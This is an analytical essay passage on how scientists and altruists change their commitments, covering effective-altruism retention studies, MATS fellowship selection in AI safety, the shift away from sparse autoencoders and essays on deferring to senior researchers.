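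Azoulay and colleagues defined each deceased scientist's subfields by searching for papers on similar subjects, regardless of who wrote them. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. The date of a death, particularly a sudden one, has little to do with how promising a subfield is, so a change that follows it probably results from the loss of the scientist. The main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

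After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to comparison subfields. Scientists who had never written a paper with the deceased published 8.6% more. The co-authors had produced only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the total rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

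Most of these additional papers came from scientists who had worked in other fields, not from the dead scientist's rivals. They took up the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and seldom built on the dead scientist's work. The number of their papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not grow.

In the few years after eminent scientists died, outsiders entered their fields with different ideas. This looks more like gatekeeping, which affects who enters a field, than persuasion, which changes what people believe. If the eminent scientists had convinced outsiders that their approach was right, the outsiders should have kept believing it after the scientists died. Few of the 452 scientists could have kept outsiders out directly, since only three sat on NIH funding panels and another three edited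 journals in the five years before their deaths.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to keep outsiders away. After a leading scientist died, outsiders published about 13% more papers in the subfield if the scientist was among the more frequently cited, and less than 4% more otherwise. Outsiders also seemed to enter less readily where the scientist's former co-authors sat on funding panels, or where researchers mostly collaborated with one another. These last patterns are only correlations, and several are not statistically significant.

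The decline among former co-authors is harder to interpret. They may have studied the topic mainly because the eminent scientist did, or they may have lost the ideas, money and equipment that made the work possible. In either case, they need not have changed their minds about the topic's importance.

A subfield can therefore look more united than it would if everyone felt free to join, because people with other approaches are working elsewhere. This selection can happen without the leader intending it, and it is not necessarily harmful. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other fields. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a dominant leader may help a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods. They warn against applying their results to other kinds of research. They expect insiders to be more likely to take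 over where the work needs expensive equipment, and much AI safety research needs a frontier lab's computing power.

### Effects on values

None of these studies shows a mentor or colleague changing what someone cares about. Values appear to be measured less than conduct or topics. Dimmock and colleagues describe two main ways misconduct could spread. Advisers may learn from their co-workers that misconduct is profitable and how to avoid getting caught, or they may absorb a branch's norms, such as a lack of respect for clients. Only the second would be a change in values, and a customer's complaint doesn't show which one occurred.

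Surveys that ask about attitudes rarely show whether the attitude or the conduct came first. *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026) surveyed 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities, who admitted to questionable practices that they did not consider serious. They may have adopted these practices because they already thought them harmless, or cognitive dissonance may have led them to find excuses afterwards.

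Pressure from others can also change people's conduct without changing their values. *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter* reports on PhD candidates in Norway between 2010 and 2020. On average, 12.8% had experienced unethical pressure over authorship and author order in the previous year, and 1.5% had been pressured to commit serious misconduct such as fabrication. A student who gives in and adds a professor's name may still think it wrong. Attitudes changed little overall during the decade, but this doesn't rule out changes in individual students during their training.

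To measure a supervisor's effect on values, researchers would need to survey the same students before and after they trained under different supervisors. Pet, Tijdink and colleagues (2026) report something close to the first survey in *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code*. They asked 332 PhD candidates at Leiden University, almost half in their first year, to name the research practices they considered most important. Most answers concerned honesty and transparency, and few mentioned independence. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody can match these answers to what the same people believe when they finish their PhDs.

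## How many people leave effective altruism, and why

To learn whether people keep their values, researchers have to find the same people again years later. Effective altruists have tried to study their own movement this way, mostly by counting how many people leave. The movement focuses mainly on health in poor countries, animal welfare, and threats to humanity's survival, especially from AI. Many members give away a tenth or more of their income, or choose a career for the good they can do in it.

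Effective altruists began counting departures because many of their plans involve waiting. Someone might invest money to give more later, or spend eight years building a CV before moving to a charity, and either plan fails if she loses interest before then. Suppose she can give $10,000 now or invest it for five years. If there is a 10% chance that she will no longer want to give, the investment has to grow by 11%, or about 2% a year, for waiting to break even. If the chance is 50%, the investment has to double, which takes about 15% a year.

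### Savoie's 38 acquaintances

The best-known estimate comes from Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift*. Savoie listed people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. They had all called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had taken some action, such as signing a giving pledge or running a local group. He put 16 in a "50%" group and 22 in a "10%" group, based on how much the movement mattered in their lives. Someone who worked long hours at one of the movement's charities belonged in the 50% group regardless of how much she donated.

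After five years, 9 of the 16 were still at about 50% and 8 of the 22 were still at about 10%. In all, 21 of the 38 had drifted, which is why people often say that half of effective altruists drift within five years.

When a reader asked where the people who left the top group had gone, Savoie took a quick look and replied that about 75%, or roughly five of the seven, had moved to the 10% group. That leaves about two of the 16 who dropped below the 10% level, which reduces the loss from the top group from 44% to about 13% and the loss across both groups from 55% to 42%. The original count also treated someone who went from 50% to 10% as having drifted, but not someone who stayed at 10% throughout, although both ended up equally involved. But a charity that relied on the first person's donations would still have lost four-fifths of them.

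The sample is small and could be biased in either direction. Savoie suspected that he had lost touch with people who left, which would make the true rate higher. But he also met many of these people when they were probably at their most enthusiastic, and people chosen at a high point tend to be less enthusiastic later, even if nothing in particular has happened to them.

### Todd's review of six estimates

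In 2020 Benjamin Todd, who then ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected Savoie's figures and five other estimates. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and doing work that its members commonly considered high-impact. He did not try to judge whether their reasons were good.

Two of the samples came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement. Another came from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire.

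| Sample | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 50% group | 16 | 5 years | 44% (about 13% if only those who fell below 10% count) |
| Savoie's 10% group | 22 | 5 years | 64% |
| The Centre's early team, 2011 | 17 | 9 years | 18% |
| Everyone at the Centre's 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | 14% |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 years | 0% |
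| People who took the movement's 2014 survey | about 1,500 | 4 years | about 40% |
| People who made the career changes that 80,000 Hours rated most highly | about 27 | about 2 years | 0% |
| Giving What We Can members | not stated | 5 years | 23%, projected from 5% a year |

The most engaged people were the least likely to leave. Six years after the retreat, about ten of the 69 people who attended had dropped out. One of them had been a speaker and none had been staff. Few people were both speakers and staff, so about 31 attendees were neither. About nine of those had left, or nearly 30%.

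Todd's own overall estimates covered a broader outcome, becoming less involved. He put the five-year chance at about 10% for the roughly 500 most engaged and socially connected members, 20% for the top 2,000, and 40% for Giving What We Can members who did little else in the movement. He expected the chance of leaving to fall the longer people stayed, and thought the most engaged had about a 70% chance of staying for their whole careers.

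A commenter pooled the five-year rates and got an average of about 23%, with a 90% interval of roughly 5% to 41%. Todd objected that the groups were too different to combine. The commenter replied that the method allowed each group to have its own rate, but accepted that 23% was not the true rate for anyone. When the model included engagement, the expected drop-out rate was 21 or 31 percentage points lower for highly engaged people than for less engaged people, depending on the assumptions. The assumptions that produced the larger gap gave rates of 7% for highly engaged people and 38% for less engaged people.

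It is hard to say whether these rates are high, because studies of other movements define leaving differently. In one survey of people aged 18 to 27 who had belonged to youth groups at Southern Baptist megachurches, 42% of those who had once been most devout no longer reported high involvement, but only 8% reported less than moderate involvement. The survey recruited people through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so it would have missed many who had left.

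### Whether engagement keeps people in

Engaged members might have stayed even if involvement did nothing to protect them from drifting, because organisers choose speakers and employers choose staff partly for their commitment. Twenty of the 24 speakers worked at effective altruist organisations by 2020. Having such a job was enough to count as still involved, so Todd's figures would not show whether some of them cared less than they had in 2014.

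Some testimony suggests that involvement has an effect. In a comment on Savoie's post, a member of the Centre's 2011 team wrote that they had all been students and volunteers, and that making a few very altruistic friends had made a huge difference to what the writer went on to do. A better test would be to fill an oversubscribed retreat by lottery and trace all the applicants five years later, but none of Todd's samples comes from such a test.

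### Later surveys and pledge records

Even for a single population, estimates of how many people stay depend heavily on the method of counting. Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* compared three estimates of how many people stay for four or five years. About 16% of people who gave an email address in one survey appeared under the same address in a later one, but many of the others may have changed address or not given one. Comparing the number of people who took an early survey with the number who later said they had joined by that year gave about 60%. This could be too high, because people who joined early but skipped the first survey would make up for some of those who left. Giving What We Can's figures suggested 74%, but this estimate extended a single year's losses over five years.

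In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism tried to trace 129 people who had worked for effective altruist organisations the year before. Its databases showed that 70% were still involved. It then checked the others by hand, mostly on LinkedIn and employers' websites, and found only six who no longer seemed to be involved, which raised the retention rate for the year to 95%.

Most of the large-scale evidence since then comes from pledge records. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* found that only about 30% of members were still recording donations five years after pledging. The full version fits a curve to the records of people who pledged between 2013 and 2023. The share recording a donation *t* years after the year they pledged is roughly

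28% + 31% × 0.52^*t*

This gives 59% in the first year, 44% in the second, 36% in the third, and 29% after five years. Most of the loss comes early, and the share then settles near 28%.

Giving What We Can members do not have to record their donations, and several wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had kept giving for years without recording it. The organisation therefore surveyed people with no recorded donation in 2023. About 10% replied, and 28 of those 48 people said they had given to highly effective charities. The researchers then contacted 50 of the people who had not replied. Six reported how much they had given to such charities, and all six said zero. Two others said they had donated but did not say how much.

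If those six are typical of the people who didn't reply, only about 40% of members gave to highly effective charities in 2023. (One sentence in the evaluation mistakenly gives 40% as the share who did not.) Six people are far too few to rely on, but the result makes it harder to believe that most members were giving without recording it. Most people who answered the follow-up intended to give again or said they had lacked income. That would count as lifestyle drift, but people who had abandoned the pledge were probably less likely to answer. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that members are dropping away faster than the organisation had estimated.

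Surveys of current members suggest much higher retention. In *EA Survey 2022*, 84.1% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years and 5.1% thought they would not. The figures in 2024 were almost the same, at 85.9% and 4.7%. But people who have left rarely answer, and the number of respondents had apparently fallen by about 40% between the two surveys. If disaffected members were among those who stopped responding, the percentages could stay level while the movement shrank.

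The biggest shock to the movement came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's main donors. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, surveyed 398 people about a year later. Compared with the year before, 39% were less engaged and 29% were more engaged. Only about 4% had stopped working on effective altruist projects and 3% had stopped donating, but 31% had stopped using the movement's name while continuing to promote its ideas or projects.

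The survey also shows that memory can be an unreliable measure of past satisfaction. Soon after the collapse, some respondents rated their satisfaction with the movement at an average of 7.4 out of 10, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. Moss and colleagues suggest that they may have been remembering a low point some weeks after the first rating, when more had come out about the scandal. That is plausible, but a researcher who had only the recollections would have underestimated how satisfied they were at the time of that rating.

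### The reasons people give

Marisa Jurczyk asked eighteen effective altruists why they or people they knew had drifted or might drift. Ten worked in jobs aligned with the movement and eleven had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, so the group was more involved than most members. Three felt they had drifted, though none had left. One blamed conflict with other members, one blamed burnout, and the third blamed both burnout and a move away from a city with an active group.

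Interviewees mentioned friends most often. One described living among people outside the movement, when "different parts of me took over". After returning to the city, the interviewee heard what others were working on, felt they were doing nothing good with their own life, and became involved again. Seven people mentioned conflict with the community as a reason to leave. Two people who worked for effective altruist organisations said that losing their jobs might make them leave. Moving or losing a job can take away friends, work and regular reminders of effective altruism at once, which may be why Savoie's acquaintances so often drifted after starting work, changing cities, marrying or having children.

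Twelve interviewees mentioned values that competed with effective altruism, and ten or more of them spoke of starting a family. One parent said family life limited how much good they could do but had not changed what they were trying to achieve. Another interviewee, who had given a tenth of their income for ten years, thought serious drift happens when people demand too much of themselves. A person who keeps failing to meet a standard can relieve the cognitive dissonance by deciding the standard is wrong, so an extreme commitment may be more fragile than a moderate one.

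These answers are mostly guesses about why people might leave. Interviewees may also have played down their doubts, because Jurczyk worked for an organisation that promoted effective altruism and some of them hoped to work for one.

### Pledges, friends and written goals

Savoie recommends that people make it harder to abandon their altruistic plans if they later lose interest. People who plan to donate later can put the money in a donor-advised fund, which can give only to registered charities, or have their employer deduct donations from their pay before they receive it. They can also choose qualifications that lead mainly to altruistic work, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics.

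These devices also prevent people from acting on good reasons to change, some more than others. Someone who puts money in a donor-advised fund can no longer spend it on a bigger house, but she can still change her mind about which charity should get it. A specialised degree is more restrictive because it also ties her to a particular way of doing good, which she may later find isn't the best. In Jurczyk's interviews, nine people had changed causes at least once while staying in the movement, so being free to change causes seems compatible with lasting commitment.

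It is unclear how well commitment devices such as the 10% pledge work. Most people who take the pledge eventually stop recording donations, although they might have given less without it. Giving What We Can found much higher retention among people who had made a temporary trial pledge before the lifelong one. The trial may have built a habit of giving, or it may have put off people who would have broken the full pledge.

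Jurczyk suggests that people write down how they rank their values, set goals based on them, find someone to hold them accountable, and spend time with others who are trying to do good. Like-minded friends are probably the most powerful of these safeguards, since so many interviewees said they depended on the community, but they also carry the greatest risk. Friends who would be disappointed by any departure put the same pressure on someone to stay whether that person has become lazy or has found a serious flaw in the movement's reasoning. Bliss's law students similarly hid their doubts from friends, and many joined corporate firms anyway.

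Jurczyk recognises the danger of groupthink and calls socialising only with effective altruists "borderline cult-like". She recommends friends who care about doing good in any form. Such friends might notice if someone stopped caring about others, without minding if that person left effective altruism. Written goals could serve the same purpose if people also wrote down what evidence would justify giving them up.

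### People who change without leaving

People can stay in the movement after their motives have changed. One of Jurczyk's interviewees sometimes felt that their reasons for working on animal welfare had little to do with animals any more: "It's all for some sort of social pressure". Every estimate in Todd's review would count this person as retained.

When a reader asked about people working outside the movement's own organisations, Todd said he would not count someone as having left if they had taken a job to do a lot of good, unless his team thought the work was "horribly misguided". This sensibly avoids treating every job change as a departure, but it makes the result depend on what the movement's leaders currently approve of. A researcher might join a frontier lab to make its models safer and then come to care mainly about making them more capable. She would probably still count as involved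 if she described her work in terms of its benefits and Todd's team found that plausible.

If the whole movement changes direction, people who keep their original priorities may look like the ones who have drifted. One interviewee who cared about malaria worried about this as others turned to AI, and another could imagine people leaving "because they're staying in place". In the movement's 2018 survey, people more involved in its groups were more likely to prioritise AI and the long-term future, and less likely to prioritise global poverty. Learning, socialisation or selection could explain this.

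Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 respondents and examined how priorities had shifted over time. To tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had responded, researchers would have to match individuals' answers across years. Wildeford could match only 15% of those who had given an email address in 2015 with answers from 2018. Matching answers would miss most of the people who left, but it could show whether those who stayed still wanted the same things.

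## How newcomers to AI safety are selected and trained

Unlike joining effective altruism, starting a career in AI safety research requires the approval of senior people at several stages. They decide whether a newcomer gets a fellowship, supervise her first project, respond to her first paper and write the reference that may get her a job. The best-documented route is MATS, a non-profit that pays new researchers to work under established ones for twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London.

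### Reading groups and a shared canon

Newcomers often start in a student reading group, where the organisers choose the books. In an interview on *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed names some that have become the community's canon, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. These writers cannot give students a job or a grant, but their books shape which questions newcomers think are important.

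Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the field in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that people interested in effective altruism, threats to humanity's survival and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In AI safety, they say, moral convictions and claims to knowledge are tied together. Chemists, by comparison, share methods but can disagree about what is worth doing with chemistry.

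Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the community sustains itself because building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. On a forum, for example, researchers post results and students learn whose opinions count. A forecast that powerful AI is only a few years away gives researchers something to debate and students a reason to change careers now. A prize pays newcomers to work on a question that its sponsors chose. Close ties speed up this process. Ahmed told Overthink that members feel such urgency that they quickly build on one another's forum posts, which have not been peer reviewed.

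Ahmed, a critic of the field, said in the same interview that established institutions had fallen for "hype". A more sympathetic observer might say that every discipline has a canon and a circle of people who read each other's drafts. The study is about how the community maintains itself, which is a separate question from whether it has changed any member's values.

### Getting a place at MATS

MATS accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and made offers to 5.7% in summer 2026. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, who come from frontier labs, non-profits and elsewhere. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, free housing and meals, and up to $16,000 a month of computing power for technical projects.

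MATS (2026) examined several years of its selection data in an unsigned working analysis, whose figures sometimes differ slightly from page to page. The summer 2026 numbers below come from the part titled *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants remaining | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | The applicants |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model |
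| Reached the mentors | 804 | A language model, scoring applications against set criteria |
| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team of mentors | 189 | Mentors |
| Received an offer | 126 | Mentors' rankings |

Until shortly before this, mentors had reviewed their own applicants from the first stage of selection. Central screening reduced their control over who got in, but they still rejected about three-quarters of the applicants who reached them.

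MATS also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and scored how closely they matched a reference answer. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Much of this gap arose before mentors saw the applications. It made almost no difference how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, an applicant had taken part in.

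The score may partly measure preparation, since a well-informed applicant can guess which risks MATS worries about most. But the people admitted agree with the reference answer more than applicants as a whole do. Much of the similarity in how fellows think about risk is there on the first day, though an observer might attribute it to their mentors.

### Who chooses the mentors

For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS asked twelve advisers to rate 87 would-be mentors. The advisers worked at safety non-profits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of frontier labs. MATS generally accepted people with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some with ratings between 5 and 7, to add variety and to offset any bias among the advisers.

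MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. This lets a small staff run a programme across many specialties without being expert in all of them. But the advisers' preferences can limit everyone below them. If the advisers underrate an approach, a student who wants to pursue it may find no mentor to apply to, even if every mentor in the programme is open-minded.

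One reader objected that MATS had described its advisers only in aggregate, so outsiders could not judge them. MATS replied that anonymity, as in peer review, would help advisers rate people more honestly, but it later published some advisers' names.

### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even an organisation with plenty of money can't grow quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision. A few larger ones could have supervised more people but were constrained by internal headcount limits.

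The interviewees said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. They valued both above credentials, interviews and even publications. They put little weight on ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS presents these findings as impressions and gives few numbers. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs.

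The field is short of supervisors whom other senior people trust, even though many people want to mentor. The 87 people who applied to mentor at MATS in winter 2024–25 wanted 223 fellows between them, and MATS expected to have room for 80. By winter 2026 it was accepting only 27% of would-be mentors. But many of the applicants did not meet the advisers' standards, and supervising a visitor for twelve weeks is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years.

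This scarcity makes each trusted mentor more influential. Suppose a junior researcher has worked closely with two people whose opinions employers respect. If one writes a lukewarm reference, the other's may make up for it. If she has worked with only one, a lukewarm reference could shut her out of much of the field. She then has a strong reason to avoid disagreeing with that mentor, who may never notice that she is holding back.

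Employers say they want independent people, which should discourage flattery. But one of the qualities they value most is "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions without constant guidance, and senior researchers decide who has it. A junior researcher who pursues an idea her mentor considers hopeless may seem original or lacking in taste.

AI may make juniors more dependent on their seniors' opinions. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over routine experiments and coding. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years. If these forecasts are right, there may be fewer junior jobs in which to develop the originality that employers increasingly value.

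### The mentored project

Fellows and mentors work out the direction of a project together, and MATS says fellows become more independent as the programme goes on. But the choice of mentor already determines much of the topic, and fellows don't always get the mentor they want. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* found that 40 of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026 joined their first-choice team, while 24 joined one they ranked fourth or lower.

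After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. More than 80% of those who apply get one, so a mentor's approval is probably easier to get at this stage than at admission.

Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher can work well without close supervision. A weaker fellow may still produce a good paper, because the mentor can supply the judgement she lacks. A fellow may also finish the project having learned a method but unable to defend the reasons for doing the work. She then has no inside view, meaning a belief she holds because she can follow the argument for it herself.

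Choosing better applicants would solve only part of this problem. Across three cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Some of the rest may depend on the project and how well the fellow and mentor get on.

### Forum posts and papers

Fellows can post their results on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that moderators there review every new user's first contribution and that established users' votes count for more. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and according to Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Senior researchers can therefore reward a newcomer with votes, membership or a thoughtful public reply.

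Defenders of forums usually argue that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay that matters as much in frontier AI as three years would elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, partly because overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

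This is a good reason not to wait for a journal before sharing results, but a weaker reason to avoid outside review altogether, because machine learning researchers routinely post a paper online immediately and also submit it to a conference. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they were too busy. Others said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last answer describes the insularity that Transformer criticises but does little to justify it.

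MATS counts more than 215 publications by its fellows in four years, with over 17,000 citations. But a published paper may not be independently checked. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person judged all ten, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Where such checks are rare, readers have more reason to rely on who wrote a paper and who praised it.

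### References and jobs

References also matter before the job market. Applicants to MATS name up to two referees, whose comments mentors can read. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of other applicants. The references may not have caused the difference, because people with such referees have often already worked in the field.

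It is also unclear how well these connections predict good work. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors later gave fellows with a referee at a safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for other fellows. Knowing where the referee worked did not improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores from the application stage. The comparison covered only 59 people, all of whom had already been accepted. It also ignored what referees wrote, so a detailed reference from someone who knows the candidate may still be very informative.

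In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, 32 of 123 respondents said the program had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that a mentor's reference had helped. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni. Of those who finished before 2026, 75% were working in AI safety or security, and 10% of alumni had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. Earlier in the year, MATS had reported 80% working in the field among people who finished before 2025. The later figure includes people who finished in 2025 and had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are leaving the field.

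At frontier labs, fellows mostly compete for research jobs. The labs usually choose their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, for jobs building safety measures into products.

The employment figures don't show what kind of work alumni do. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, which is based on an earlier survey, reports that three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more able. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model). Someone in that position might have stopped caring about safety, see the job as a way to make models safer, or have needed work.

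### The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders in mechanistic interpretability can show how juniors respond when senior researchers take up a method and later lose interest in it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge or a mistake in computer code. Interest grew quickly after October 2023, when Anthropic researchers used the method to extract thousands of features, many of them readable, from a very small language model.

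Many senior people were already enthusiastic about interpretability. It was among the directions that most excited the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought it was the only way to completely rule out that a model was deceiving people. But Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more of the field's effort to go into testing models' behavior from the outside.

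Many junior researchers took up interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in a 2024 paper about why everyone wanted to join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested whether they helped detect harmful requests, and found that a much simpler classifier, trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. Late that year Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was also pulling back from some other interpretability work. Nanda also mentors MATS fellows, whom he chooses through a separate process, so his change of priorities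 could directly affect junior researchers.

Some juniors helped produce the evidence against sparse autoencoders, so not all of them simply followed famous researchers in and out of the subject. A month before the announcement, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, two students at MIT, reported with Nanda and others that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods at a similar kind of task. DeepMind also published its experiments along with its decision, so a junior who read them and changed projects could have been following the results, even if she heard about them from a senior person.

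MATS had also begun to shift its research away from interpretability before these results came out. For winter 2024–25 it accepted relatively few interpretability researchers as mentors, although these mentors received a slightly larger share of the fellows. If fewer fellows then worked on interpretability, this would be partly because there were fewer places to do so. As with the fields that lost an eminent scientist, a change in who can enter the field may look like a change of opinion.

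Counting new sparse autoencoder projects by month and by mentor would help show whether fellows follow people or research results. Paper counts are less useful because papers come out months after researchers choose a topic. Anthropic's researchers continued to work with closely related methods after DeepMind's announcement. If fellows with DeepMind mentors dropped the subject and fellows with Anthropic mentors kept going, though both groups had read the same results, they were probably following people. If both groups dropped it at about the same time, the results are a more likely explanation.

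### Adopting a mentor's methods and adopting a mentor's values

If a fellow trains sparse autoencoders because her mentor does, she has adopted a method. She may still think her mentor's employer is reckless, or that her mentor worries about the wrong risks. She has adopted her mentor's values only if she has come to care about different things, such as the employer's success or her standing among its researchers.

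The evidence from MATS is mostly about methods and topics. Fellows work on what their mentors work on, at least during the programme, though many chose those mentors because they already liked the topic. The evidence about values is mainly about selection. Applicants who rank risks in the expected order are more likely to get in.

Mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment", along with their skill, research and knowledge of AI safety. But MATS found that the four ratings are so closely correlated that they mostly reflect one overall judgement. A mentor may therefore give a fellow a high mark for mission alignment mainly because they think the fellow is good at research. Mentors also can't record how committed a fellow was before they met.

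Selection could change the field's values even if mentors influenced nobody. In a public exchange about MATS, a critic worried that the programme was bringing in people who did not care much about catastrophic risk. Someone replying on MATS's behalf said that mentors increasingly look for skill at running experiments, and that this is good because fellows can learn strategy on the job. If these mentors choose skilled people who care less about safety, the field's average commitment to safety will fall even if no individual's values change.

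MATS could easily find out more by asking applicants to rank the same risks again a year after the programme, because it already has a record of their views from before they met their mentors. The 63 people it put on the waiting list in summer 2026 would make a useful comparison group, since at least one mentor had also ranked each of them as a candidate. The exercise would show whether fellows' beliefs about the risks had moved towards their mentors', but a fellow could give the same ranking both times and care much less about the risks the second time.

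## Deferring to senior researchers in AI safety

A fellow who comes to rank the risks from AI as her mentor does may have formed an inside view by working through the arguments, or she may simply be deferring to the mentor. Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, sees no sharp line between the two, because people start by deferring and gradually work out more of the argument for themselves. (Forecasters use "inside view" differently, for an intuitive judgement made without looking up how often similar things have happened.)

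### The pressure to have independent views

Nanda wrote the essay while working at Anthropic, about two years after he began moving into the field. People had told him to form an inside view and not just work on things because cleverer people cared about them. He took this to mean that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI was a real danger and which research direction was best. Since the experts disagreed, this seemed impossible, and the stress almost made him give up.

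Instead, he took three internships in a year and asked the researchers he met how their work would reduce the risk. He then joined Anthropic to work under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, though he wasn't sure it was the best choice. After more than a year of full-time research, he was still confused about a lot and deferring on some points. He thinks this is normal, since a PhD takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow topic.

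Nanda doubts that thinking for oneself makes beliefs more accurate, because it isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and averaging several of their opinions should be safer still. He values inside views mainly because people struggle to stay motivated when they don't believe in their work, and because researchers make many small decisions that depend on understanding why the work matters. Independent thinkers may also notice errors that everyone else has missed, but he would spend at most 5% of his effort on that.

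He does make deference conditional on whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn when a proof has failed, while moral philosophers get much less correction. By this standard, a junior researcher can safely defer to a mentor about whether an experiment was sound. She has less reason to defer about whether working at a frontier lab makes a catastrophe less likely, because the mentor has probably never had the chance to be proved wrong about that.

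Nanda also gives a reason to adopt a senior person's views without being convinced of them. Suppose ten good researchers all believe different things. A newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but she will get more done by picking one and working as if that person were right. Nanda therefore prioritized absorbing Olah's ways of thinking. The danger is that a working assumption turns into a belief, as it did for the law student who repeated an interview answer until he believed it.

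### Marking the steps taken on trust

People can defer without losing track of what they have checked. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, borrows a method from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who has not yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the step for now and check the rest. Shlegeris suggests writing out the argument for one's own work and similarly marking every step one has not verified.

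He had needed this himself. He first became convinced that AI safety research was useful because machines cleverer than people would matter enormously and nobody knew what goal to give them. He later saw that he had skipped several questions, such as whether AI would improve gradually enough for people to adjust, and whether anyone could do useful work before knowing how such systems would be built. He thinks these questions have good answers, but at the time he had not noticed that he needed to answer them.

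Someone who has written "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" can go on believing it, but she now knows what kind of new information should change her mind. If she dates her list of beliefs and reasons, she also has a record of her views to compare with later ones. Researchers need such records to detect value drift and rarely have them.

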